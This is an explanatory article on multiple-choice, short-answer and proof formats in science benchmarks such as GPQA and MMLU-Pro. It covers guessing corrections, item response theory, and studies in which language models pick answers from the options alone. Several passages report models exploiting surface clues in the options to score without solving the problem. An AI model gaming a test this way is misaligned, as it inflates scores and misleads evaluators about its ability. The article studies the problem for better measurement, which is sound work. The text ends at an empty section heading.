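# Multiple-Choice, Short-Answer and Proof Formats in Tests of Scientific Reasoning

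## The answer formats and the science tests that use them

A test of scientific reasoning is a set of questions, usually in physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics, that require working something out as well as remembering it. Schools and universities give these tests to students, and developers of language models, the AI systems that read and write text, give them to their models. Developers call a fixed set of questions with known answers a benchmark.

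An answer format is a rule for what the test-taker hands in and how a marker scores it. In a multiple-choice question, the test-taker picks the answer from a list. A short-answer question has no list, and only the final number, formula, word or phrase counts. In a full-solution question, the marker scores the working, either step by step or as a proof. Short-answer and full-solution questions are both called "open-ended" because they show no options. The format affects the score even when the science being tested is the same.

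### One question, three formats

Here is an invented question: "A stone falls from rest from a height of 45 m. Take g, the acceleration due to gravity, as 10 m/s² and ignore air resistance. How long does the stone take to reach the ground?" This text, without any options, is the stem. A body that accelerates steadily from rest covers a distance h = ½gt² in time t, so t = √(2h/g) = √(90/10) = √9 = 3 seconds.

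In the multiple-choice version, the stem is followed by four options, 1.5 s, 3 s, 4.5 s and 9 s, and the marker checks only one letter. A careful question-writer bases each of the three wrong options, called distractors, on a likely mistake. Someone who forgets the square root gets 9 s. Someone who treats g as a speed divides 45 by 10 and gets 4.5 s. Someone who uses the landing speed of 30 m/s for the whole fall divides 45 by 30 and gets 1.5 s.

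In the short-answer format, the stem has no answer options, only a blank line for the response. The reference answer, which the test writers consider correct, is 3 s. The marker has to decide whether a response is equivalent to it. "3.0 seconds" clearly is, but a bare "3", or the 3.03 s that comes from using g = 9.8 m/s², requires a judgment.

As a full-solution question, it needs a marking scheme, also called a rubric: a list of steps or criteria, each worth points. A small one for the stone might run:

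- 2 points for the equation h = ½gt², or for another sound route, such as dividing the height by the average speed of 15 m/s
- 1 point for rearranging it to t = √(2h/g), or the equivalent step on another route
- 1 point for 3 s, with the unit

The same behaviour then earns quite different marks.

| What the test-taker does | Multiple-choice | Short answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derives 3 s correctly | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
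| Starts from h = ½gt², forgets the square root, answers 9 s | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Gives 3 s with no working | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Has no idea and guesses | 1 of 1, one time in four | Almost always 0 | Almost always 0 |

### Picking out an answer and producing one

The largest gap in that table is between tests with options and tests without them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes it in terms of the set of correct answers to each question. For the stone, the set contains "3 s", "3.0 seconds", "three seconds" and every other way of writing the same time. When a test gives only the stem, the test-taker has to produce a response, and the marker has to decide whether it belongs to that set. Listing options shrinks the set to a single entry, which makes marking trivial, but it also puts the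 correct answer on the page, so the test-taker only has to tell it apart from the distractors. Chandak and colleagues call producing an answer a generative task and telling answers apart a discriminative one. They object to options because people use language models to produce answers, so a test of telling answers apart measures something else.

Test builders chose multiple-choice questions for practical reasons. Marking them is fast, objective and easy to automate, while human experts are too slow and too expensive for the number of tests that developers want to run. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested more than 50 models on *MMLU-Pro*, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, which makes over 600,000 responses. At one minute each, a human marker would need about 10,000 hours. Their program instead searches each response for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter from A to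 J, tries a looser search if that fails, and as a last resort picks an option at random.

Answer options move the labour from marking to writing the questions, since somebody has to think up wrong answers that a knowledgeable person might believe.

### GPQA

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A" benchmark, in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The question-writers held or were pursuing a PhD in the field they wrote about, and earned almost $100 an hour on average. They had to write questions that only fellow specialists could answer. They also had to supply three distractors for each question and explain why these were plausible and why they were wrong.

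An expert in the same field then answered each question and commented on it, and the writer revised it. Another expert answered the revised version. Finally, three non-experts, who specialized in other fields (a physicist on a chemistry question, say), tried it with unrestricted web access and large bonuses for correct answers. They spent over half an hour on each question on average. "Google-proof" means that skilled outsiders like these mostly fail even with a search engine and plenty of time. The work cost about $120,000, or a little over $200 for each of the 546 questions that Rein and colleagues collected.

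GPQA has three nested question sets. The extended set contains all 546 questions. The main set of 448 leaves out the weakest, judged by how the experts and non-experts had answered. The Diamond set is a further selection of 198, and developers usually report scores on it. A question entered Diamond if both experts got it right and most of the non-experts got it wrong. Rein and colleagues also admitted questions that only one expert got right, if the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

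The widely quoted human scores, 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, are for the extended set of 546 questions, where blind guessing would give 25%. Rein and colleagues reviewed the experts' wrong answers and found that in a quarter of them the expert had described a slip of their own. Counting those cases as agreement with the question-writer raises the expert score on the extended set to 65 + ¼ × 35, or about 74%. This adjustment corrects for errors by the experts who answered, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) explains the 74% as the result of discounting flawed questions.

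Later sources also attach these scores to the wrong questions. Zollicoffer and colleagues give 65% and 34% in their description of the 448-question set, while Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a widely used page of model scores, gives them for the 198 questions of Diamond. The 34% cannot be right for Diamond. If at least two of the three non-experts failed each Diamond question, their average there is at most one third. The experts' 65% doesn't apply to Diamond either, because selecting questions that experts got right raises their score. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives GPQA's expert baseline as 70%, which matches neither the 65% nor the 74%. Comparing a model's Diamond score with "the human 65%" therefore compares results on two different sets of questions, and experts found the Diamond set easier.

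The 74% figure also gives a rough measure of how many questions are sound. If experts in the same field agree with the writer on 74% of the extended set, up to 26% of it may be ambiguous or wrong. Diamond should have far fewer such questions, but two experts can agree with a writer for the wrong reasons. Rein has estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions have one objectively correct answer, a range that also appears in *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025). He guessed that the true share is near the top, but had no measurement to back this. The best models now score above 95% on Diamond, and Vals AI has labeled its *GPQA Diamond* page "archived" since it stopped running the test on new models.

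### Tests with up to ten options

One response to lucky guesses is to add distractors. Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro from MMLU, an older benchmark with four-option questions in 57 subjects. They removed 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly, added problems from other collections, and had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, write six more distractors per question. Human reviewers then checked the options that a second model had flagged as possibly correct. Across all the sources, they found and deleted 2,266 supposedly wrong options that were in fact right, so the finished test averages 9.47 options per question rather than ten. They also discarded proof problems, which don't suit a multiple-choice format.

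*SuperGPQA* (2025) has a similar format but covers much more, with 26,529 questions in 285 graduate-level subfields and an average of 9.67 options per question. It comes from a different team than GPQA, the research group M-A-P with ByteDance. PhD-level experts chose source material, preferably textbook problems with worked solutions, and students at leading Chinese universities rewrote it as multiple-choice questions with extra distractors. Many of the questions therefore started out like the plain "3 s" version of the stone question, and the options were added later. Its builders found that converted calculation problems separated strong models from weak ones better than ready-made multiple-choice questions did.

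### Mixed formats and marked solutions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) combines two formats. Of its 2,500 questions, 24% are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the other 76% are short-answer. About 14% of all questions include an image. Nearly 1,000 specialists from over 500 institutions wrote the questions, which cover mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities.

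A short-answer question went forward to human reviewers only if several leading models failed to solve it, and a multiple-choice question if the models, on average, did worse than random guessing. Phan and colleagues also encouraged question writers to change a question, for instance by altering the number of options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Low early scores on this benchmark therefore partly reflect how the questions were selected, as its makers acknowledge. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from the benchmark.

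FrontierScience, from OpenAI, uses both open-ended formats. Its public part has 100 short-answer questions in the style of the science olympiads, written by former medallists and national coaches, and 60 research problems, each with a 10-point marking scheme. A language model does the marking, and a response to a research problem needs at least seven points to count as a success. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI note that requiring an easily verified answer often leaves less room for open problems, but they expect the rubric-marked scores to be noisier.

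Full-solution questions appear mainly in the olympiads, which are international contests for school students. Under the statutes available from RSEF, the Spanish physics society, the International Physics Olympiad takes two days, one for theory and one for an experiment. The theory paper carries 30 marks and the experiment 20. Markers award points for very small steps. In APhO's *Theory Marking Scheme* (2024), the official scheme for the Asian Physics Olympiad, the first part of a problem about a water fountain is worth 0.5 points, with 0.2 for the equation of horizontal motion and 0.3 for the vertical one. The vertical equation is essentially the one that governs the stone.

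Mathematics olympiads ask for proofs, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives seven points for a complete solution. At both kinds of contest, official markers propose a mark, and the leaders of the student's team, who know the subject, can argue for a different one. Multiple-choice options were meant to avoid this slow and expensive process, but it can also work for AI systems. In 2025 the official IMO judges marked solutions by AI systems on the same criteria as the students' papers, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) notes that this went smoothly.

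## How much of a multiple-choice score can come from guessing

Someone who has no idea how long the stone takes to fall still gets the mark one time in four. To see what such luck adds over a whole test, suppose that on every question a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly among the k options. Let p be the share of questions the test-taker knows. One guess in k succeeds on the remaining share, 1 − p, so the expected score is

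s = p + (1 − p)/k

Rearranging gives the share known:

p = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

This chance-corrected score is 0 for someone who scores exactly the chance level, 1/k, and 1 for someone who answers every question correctly. An equivalent formula is p = s − (1 − s)/(k − 1), which subtracts 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer. With four options, a blind guesser gets on average three questions wrong for every one right, so three wrong answers suggest one mark gained by luck.

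Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA on average. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, according to Zollicoffer and colleagues. The highest GPQA Diamond score that Artificial Analysis lists is now 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Test-taker | Question set | Raw score | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts | Extended | 34% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | Diamond | 39% | 19% |
| Experts | Extended | 65% | 53% |
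| GPT-6 Astra | Diamond | 96.3% | 95.1% |

Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4's score by about half and GPT-6 Astra's by little more than a point. It also raises the ratio of the experts' score to the non-experts' from less than two to more than four.

### Noise, gaps and the number of options

A guesser's score also varies by luck from one attempt to the next. For someone who guesses blindly on all 198 Diamond questions, the standard error (the typical distance between a score and its long-run average) is √(0.25 × 0.75/198) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. About 95% of blind guessers would score between 19% and 31%, so GPT-4's 39% is too high for blind guessing alone.

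Luck affects a score less when the test-taker knows more of the answers. If GPT-6 Astra can answer 95.1% of the questions without guessing, it guesses on about ten, and luck typically moves its score by 0.7 points in a single run. Artificial Analysis reports scores of 96.3% and 96.1% for two settings of this model. Lucky guesses could easily produce that difference, which is less than half a question.

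Guessing also narrows the expected gap between two test-takers' scores. The gap is s₁ − s₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − 1/k), where p is the share of questions a test-taker knows and k is the number of options, so with four options a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes a 15-point difference in score. The correction for guessing restores the 20 points and keeps the test-takers in the same order, but it multiplies the noise by the same factor, from 3.1 points to 4.1 for the blind guesser, so the two are no easier to tell apart.

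With ten options, chance level falls to 10%, a 20-point difference in knowledge becomes an 18-point difference in expected score, and the standard error of a blind guesser's score on 198 questions falls to 2.1 points. Someone who knows 40% of the answers expects to score 55% with four options and 46% with ten, while someone who knows 95% expects 96.25% with four and 95.5% with ten. Extra options therefore mostly improve the measurement of weak test-takers.

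Adding options makes guessing less effective only if the new distractors are believable. A test-taker who can rule out six of ten options at a glance is left with a four-option question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, found that harder sets of options did not reliably reduce what language models gain from seeing them, and for some models the gain grew. They count only the gain beyond blind guessing. A model that solves 60% of the questions without options should score 60 + 40/4 = 70% with four options if it guesses on the rest, so only the score above 70% counts.

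Testers can also reduce the effect of guessing by asking each question several times and counting only those that the model gets right every time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a blind guesser has about a one in ten million chance of getting a five-option question right ten times out of ten. On Diamond, even three runs would cut the number of questions a blind guesser gets right from about 50 to 3. But this works only if the guesses are independent. A model that always picks the third option when it doesn't know the answer will get the same result each time, unless the tester shuffles the options between runs.

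### Partial knowledge and misleading options

The psychometrician Frederic Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that test-takers either know the answer or guess blindly "usually totally implausible".

On a four-option test, someone who knows 40% of the answers, can rule out two options on another 30% of the questions, and guesses blindly on the rest has an expected score of 40 + 15 + 7.5 = 62.5%. The correction for guessing reduces this to 50%. The 10 points above the 40% the person knows are credit for ruling out options. In general, ruling out m of k options and guessing among the rest earns an expected m/((k − m)(k − 1)) of a mark per question after the correction.

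| Options ruled out, of four | Chance that the guess is right | Worth after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0 |
| One | 33% | 0.11 |
| Two | 50% | 0.33 |
| Three | 100% | 1 |

Whether the extra credit is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Han (2012), in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, counts ruling out options as a way of solving the problem, because it takes knowledge, and uses "guessing" only for completely random choices. On that view, the test-taker earned those 10 points. But the corrected score is a poor guide to how many questions the same person could answer without options. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, warns against reading it that way and calls "correction for guessing" a misnomer. People also recognize answers they could not have produced, and Frary sees no way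 to predict from theory how much this adds, so it has to be measured by experiment.

Attractive distractors cause an error in the other direction, because the formula deducts marks for lucky guesses that never happened. A student who picks 9 s in the stone problem has worked out that answer rather than guessed it. If a student knows 70% of the answers and falls for a distractor like this on the other 30%, the formula lowers the score from 70% to 60%. With more distractors like this, a score can drop below chance. A student who knows 10% of the answers, falls for a distractor on 60% and guesses blindly on 30% has an expected score of 17.5%. The corrected score is then −10%, which makes no sense as a share of answers known.

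Han gives an example of how much depends on the choice of distractors. The question is how many prime numbers there are below 20, and the answer is 8. Someone who wrongly counts 1 as a prime gets 9, and loses the mark if 9 is an option. If the options are 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190, the same person sees that 9 is missing, rules out every number but 8 as far too small or too large, and gets the mark despite the same gap in knowledge.

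Students often fall into such traps. In *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026), about 80% of the wrong answers to one group of low-scoring questions matched the distractor that represented a specific known misconception. Blind guessing would have spread them evenly over the distractors. In 13 of 14 comparisons, students with higher total scores who got such a question wrong were more likely than lower-scoring students to choose the misconception. Wrong answers to other low-scoring questions were more scattered, as they would be if students were simply confused.

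Humanity's Last Exam filtered for multiple-choice questions on which models scored below chance, which favoured questions with tempting wrong options. Formatting can also push a score below chance. Epoch AI awards no points on GPQA Diamond if a model does not give its answer in the required form. MMLU-Pro instead uses a random option when no answer can be extracted, and that option is correct about one time in ten.

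### Deducting marks for wrong answers

Examiners can build the correction into the marking by giving 1 mark for a right answer, deducting 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one and giving 0 for a blank, where k is the number of options. In one of Frary's examples, a student taking a 50-question test with five options per question gets 25 right and 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank, for a score of 25 − 12/4 = 22. If nobody leaves a blank, this method ranks people exactly as a count of right answers does, so the deduction matters only if it changes which questions people answer.

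If a wrong answer loses a third of a mark, a blind guess among four options gains nothing on average, because it earns 1 mark only a quarter of the time. Guessing raises the expected score once a test-taker can rule out one option. Someone who does that on 15 four-option questions and guesses among the remaining options expects 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a gain of 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔ marks. Test-takers used to be told not to guess when unsure. Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that people who ignored this advice were likely to outscore equally able people who followed it, and most instructions now encourage guessing when a test-taker can rule something out.

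Some people still leave questions blank because they are timid or believe that the deduction punishes guessing, and they tend to lose marks they deserve. Frary cites studies in which people went back to questions they had left blank and got more of them right than chance would predict. Leaving a question blank helps only the misinformed, who would have confidently chosen a wrong answer.

The reason for deducting marks for wrong answers is that a blank then scores 0, the average mark for a blind guess, without the random variation. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, a 1988 dissertation, sets out Lord's 1975 argument that scores with deductions are more reliable than a count of right answers if people leave blank only the questions on which they would guess blindly. That condition is hard to meet, and Frary reports that experiments have not consistently favoured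 either method.

Lord (1962) calculated in *Formula Scoring and Validity* that dropping deductions for wrong answers usually does little harm to a test's validity, meaning how well its scores reflect what it should measure. He added that the loss can look larger when expressed in test length, because a test with deductions can reach the same validity with fewer questions. A research summary by the Paris School of Economics concludes that a test with many questions estimates ability better if everyone answers, even the weakest candidates, and that the best marking rule then penalizes blanks. This advice fits benchmarks for language models, which usually have hundreds or thousands of questions. If the models answer every question, deductions would leave their ranking unchanged.

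### The three-parameter model

The simple correction assumes the same rate of luck on every question. Item response theory drops that assumption. It is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that Birnbaum introduced in 1968, the probability that someone of ability θ answers a question correctly is

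P(θ) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises around that difficulty, and c is the lower limit, the probability for the weakest test-takers. If c = 1/k and p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), the equation again becomes s = p + (1 − p)/k. On a four-option question with c = 0.25, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success.

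Unlike the simple correction, this model can change a ranking. When a weak test-taker gets a very hard question right, luck is the more likely explanation, so the answer barely raises their estimated ability. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted the model to more than 3,000 language models on five benchmarks. Between 23% and 31% of them ranked more than ten places higher or lower than they did by accuracy. Ten places is a small move among so many models, and guessing is only part of the reason, because the method also gives more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones.

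Practitioners first called c the guessing parameter because they expected it to be near 1/k. Lord found in 1974 that the estimates were often lower, probably because weak test-takers were choosing attractive distractors. Specialists then renamed it the "pseudo-guessing" parameter. *Dichotomous IRT Models*, a teaching module, gives the usual value of c as below 0.3.

The number of options does not determine c for language models either. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) estimated c for SNLI and MNLI, two collections of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Both offer the same three answers, but SNLI has many questions that are easy to guess correctly, while MNLI has more with a low c.

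Estimating c is difficult because quite different combinations of a, b and c can produce nearly the same curve over the range of ability where most test-takers lie. Han proposed fixing c at 1/k and found that this made the estimates more stable without fitting the data any worse. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does the same for language models, on the grounds that they always give an answer, so even the worst should score 1/k.

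That reasoning fails when a distractor draws the models away from the correct answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for questions with faulty reference answers. They fixed c at chance level while estimating the models' abilities, but let it vary when they examined individual questions. Fixing c in both steps reduced their method's ability to find errors more than any other change they made to the parameter limits.

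### Weak language models on hard questions

The simple formula would suit language models if they chose at random whenever a question was too hard for them. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, examined 189 models on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave each option when answering immediately, with no written reasoning. Their statistical model allows each language model to shift towards its own habit, such as favouring a certain position in the list, as questions get harder for it.

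The evidence for a separate guessing habit is thin. When Fei and colleagues removed it from their statistical model, accuracy at predicting right and wrong answers fell only from 83.95% to 83.80%. The wrong answers are stronger evidence against blind guessing, because blind guesses would look alike whatever the ability of the model that made them. Knowing which distractor a model chose roughly doubled the information that a question gave about its ability. Estimates of ability from wrong answers alone also put the models in nearly the same order as estimates from all the data, with a rank correlation of 0.94. These results are for immediate answers, though, and models that write out their working first may make different mistakes.

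Stronger models can also do worse than weaker ones on some questions, a pattern Land and Bikel found in 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions they analyzed. Weak models answered these almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible distractor. On such questions, random guessing, which has a 25% chance of being right, can score higher than a strong model. One of the six asks which of four molecules has a certain kind of symmetry. The reference answer is a large molecule of fused rings, and the main distractor is triisopropyl borate.

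The same pattern would appear if the reference answer were wrong, and Land and Bikel point out that one cannot distinguish the two cases from the models' answers alone. The six questions are just under 4% of those they analyzed, and GPT-6 Astra still gets about the same share of Diamond wrong. A few traps or faulty questions can therefore affect scores at the top of the ranking more than blind guessing, which adds little more than a point to those scores.

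## What the options reveal when the question is hidden

Chance level is 1/k only if the options look equally likely to someone who doesn't know the answer, and often they don't. Suppose a test-taker sees these four options but not the stem:

- A: 30 m/s, downwards
- B: 30 m/s, upwards
- C: 45 m/s, downwards
- D: 15 m/s, downwards

Three options have "downwards" and two have "30 m/s". Only A has both, and it is the correct answer, the velocity at which the falling stone lands. This pattern arises because people often write distractors by changing one part of the correct answer. Here B reverses the direction, C gives the height of the fall as the speed, and D gives the average speed. Each distractor keeps one part of the correct answer, so the correct answer has more in common with the distractors than they have with one another.

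Small changes would add more clues. If the writer calculated the right answer with g = 9.8 m/s² and made up the distractors, A would read 29.7 m/s in a list of round numbers. If the writer then added "ignoring air resistance" to put A beyond dispute, A would also be the longest option. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* attributes the frequent extra length of correct options to this wish to make them indisputable. It also lists wording clues such as "always" and "never", which usually make a statement false. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* illustrates a logical clue with a blood test question in which three of the five options are low, normal and high blood sugar. Every patient has one of the three, so a student can ignore the other two options.

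Removing a clue from the options can make guessing easier for test-takers who read the question. If D became "45 m/s, upwards", each speed and each direction would appear twice, and the list alone would no longer favour any option. But a test-taker who reads the question knows that a falling stone doesn't land moving upwards, so they can rule out B and D and guess correctly half the time.

### Test-wiseness in people

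Exam researchers described this skill long before language models existed. Thorndike introduced the idea of test-wiseness in 1951. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness* quotes Millman, Bishop and Ebel's 1965 definition of it as the "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test" and the test-taking situation to get a high score.

*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-question tests of this skill. Each had four questions for each of six clues, including the length of the correct option and "convergence", the term for the shared-parts clue in the stone example. A group of 39 new medical students averaged about 65%, more than guessing would give even with only two options per question. Carter (1986), in *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, found that seventh-graders were also quite proficient at using such clues, while teachers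 seemed unaware that they were providing them.

The effect on ordinary exams looks smaller. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, students averaged 66% on questions whose longest option was correct and 62% on questions without that flaw. These were different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Always picking the longest option can still beat chance. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026), this rule was right on 34.6% of 839 four-option questions from Spanish entrance exams for specialist training in the health professions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

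### Training a model on the options alone

Chandak and colleagues trained a model to find any clues in the options, not only those a person could name. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, to pick the correct answer from the options without seeing the question. If a benchmark came with a separate set of training questions, they used that. Otherwise they split the test questions in half at random, trained the model on one half and scored it on the other. They therefore never scored the model on items it had trained on, but it could learn the habits of the people or programs that wrote the options.

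| Benchmark | Chance level | Choices-only accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

Choices-only accuracy is the score a model gets when it sees the options but not the question. Chandak and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on the share of questions that can be solved this way, because a better classifier might find clues that theirs missed. The raw scores include lucky guesses, though, so the chance-corrected column is the safer lower bound. By that measure, a model can answer about a third of MMLU-Pro questions from the options alone.

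Two MMLU-Pro questions that the trained model got right show what it may have learned. One asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands. Nine of the ten options are numbers followed by "J/K", and the correct one is a bare "0". The other asks which components of eukaryotic cells bacteria lack. The correct option lists six, and each of the others lists three.

### Why ten options did not remove the clue

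MMLU-Pro has more than twice as many options per question as MMLU, but the trained model scored slightly higher on it. Extra distractors can be believable and still differ in style from the original options. GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of the added distractors, and one writer's options tend to resemble each other. A classifier that learned only to recognize the six added distractors could guess among the original four options and score 25%, two and a half times chance level. If it also did as well on those four as Qwen3-4B did on MMLU, it would score 39%, close to the 41% that Chandak and colleagues measured. This calculation is simplified, because MMLU-Pro also includes questions from other collections.

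Results on other benchmarks also suggest that correct answers and distractors differ in style. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer letter. Accuracy was highest, at 58.5%, on HellaSwag, a four-option test of choosing the right continuation of a text. It was the only one of the three in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the distractors.

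Cleaning up an existing benchmark doesn't reliably solve the problem. Other researchers built GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, to reduce such flaws, and untrained models given only the options scored lower on it. But Chandak and colleagues' trained model reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. The filtering removed the clues that untrained models could use but left those that a model could learn to use.

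*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports similar trouble with legal questions. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new distractors for 113 questions, it could find the correct answer without the question 38.1% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the original human-written distractors. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the increase may be partly luck, but testers can easily avoid the risk by not using a model to write distractors for a test that models from its own family will take. Replacing the distractors with correct answers to other questions didn't work either. When these resembled the question, they also resembled one another, and the correct answer became the odd one out. When they resembled the correct answer, it became the option most like the others. No selection rule brought accuracy down to chance level.

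For each GPQA question, the same expert wrote the correct answer and the distractors, which removes one source of clues. Chandak and colleagues say GPQA was built with explicit measures against such shortcuts, and contrast it with SuperGPQA, which was made with help from language models.

It is hard to measure how well this worked, because GPQA is so small. Splitting the 198 Diamond questions in half would leave 99 for training a classifier and 99 for scoring it. The standard error of a blind guesser's score on 99 questions is 4.4 points, so a classifier could beat chance by eight points through luck alone. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the skilled non-experts, who scored only 34% on the extended set even though they could use the question, the web and any clue in the options. The options cannot have helped them much, though a model may notice patterns that people miss.

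### Reasoning over the options without training

Models taking a test have not normally trained on half of its answers. Raman and colleagues measured what models can do without such training. They gave 27 models the options from 15 benchmarks, hid the questions and let the models write out their reasoning before choosing. Most scored above chance, and the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, did so by 13 points. Every reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out long working before answering, beat every non-reasoning model. Some non-reasoning models scored below chance because features of the wrong options led them to choose those options.

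The extra options in MMLU-Pro made it harder for most models without training to answer from the options alone. After correction for chance, most scored lower than they did on MMLU. Non-reasoning models typically scored 5% to 10% after this correction, or about 15% to 19% before it. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when simply asked to choose, against 41% after training. Many of the clues in MMLU-Pro therefore seem to be habits of its particular writers, which a model has to learn from examples.

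The origin of the distractors also mattered. Models tended to score below chance on benchmarks that began as short-answer questions and had options added later. Most of these options were wrong answers that other language models had given to the same questions. These distractors may work because an error made by one model is likely to look right to another.

Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct", which was the right choice a quarter of the time. Reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, often after reasoning that they faced a trick question. Their lead over the other models fell from 12.6% to 5.3%.

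Models may also use real knowledge to choose among the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read 180 explanations that three models wrote while answering school science questions from the options alone. Sometimes the models relied on superficial clues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. From "oil, coal, trees, aluminum", one model inferred that the question was about renewable resources and chose trees. The models' guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when they chose the correct option and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, though these explanations passed three checks for consistency with the models' choices.

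Working out a question from its answer choices takes knowledge of the subject, so high choices-only accuracy does not always mean the test is badly written. Working out the question is still different from solving the problem, because spotting the one renewable resource in a list is much easier than calculating an entropy change.

### Do models use the clues when they can see the question?

A student who could guess an answer from the options may still work it out properly. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They searched six collections of common-sense questions for pairs in which each question's correct answer could serve as a distractor for the other. In one pair, both questions have the options "the sun" and "the rain", but the sun is correct for one and the rain for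 the other. A model that ignores the questions will choose the same option both times and get only one right.

They gave 12 models 820 such questions and compared the ranking with the one from the original collections. A model that owed its high rank to clues in the options should have fallen in the new ranking, but none fell far. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models, was 0.88 and 0.91 in two versions of the experiment. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so about four pairs changed order in the first version and three in the second.

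This is good evidence that the top models were not merely better at exploiting options. But if all the models relied on clues to about the same extent, all their scores would be too high and their ranking would stay the same. The models also predate today's reasoning models, and the questions tested common sense rather than graduate-level science.

Newer evidence is mixed. García-Hidalgo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on surface features such as length, position and absolute terms, and it found the correct option in 34.4% of the Spanish exam questions. Versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 were no more likely to answer those questions correctly than the rest, after adjusting for how hard people had found them. But all 12 model set-ups got the same 81% of the questions right, so there were few on which a clue could have made a difference. On SuperGPQA, by contrast, Balepur and colleagues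 found that three models answering without written reasoning scored almost as well from the options alone as with the question. The gap between the two scores widened when the models reasoned first. Clues may account for much of a model's score when it knows little about the subject.

### What a choices-only score establishes

When a model scores well above chance from the choices alone, 1/k is too low an estimate of what someone can score without solving the problems. But subtracting the choices-only score from the model's normal score doesn't show how much of the normal score came from clues. As Balepur and Rudinger point out, the model may also know the answers to the questions that have clues.

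The choice of baseline can greatly change a model's chance-corrected score. A model that scores 80% on MMLU-Pro can solve 78% of the questions if it guesses blindly on the rest. If it gets 41% of the rest right from clues in the options, as the trained Qwen3-4B did on the whole test, it can solve 66%. A model without that training probably falls between the two.

A score near chance doesn't prove that the options are free of clues, since a different model or more training might find some. It also doesn't rule out that the options help a model that can read the question, a possibility Raman and colleagues tested separately.

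Choices-only tests also help repair individual questions. One school science question asks which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the four objects, correctly chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, and the model then chose the glass bottle.

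## How seeing the options helps a model that reads the question

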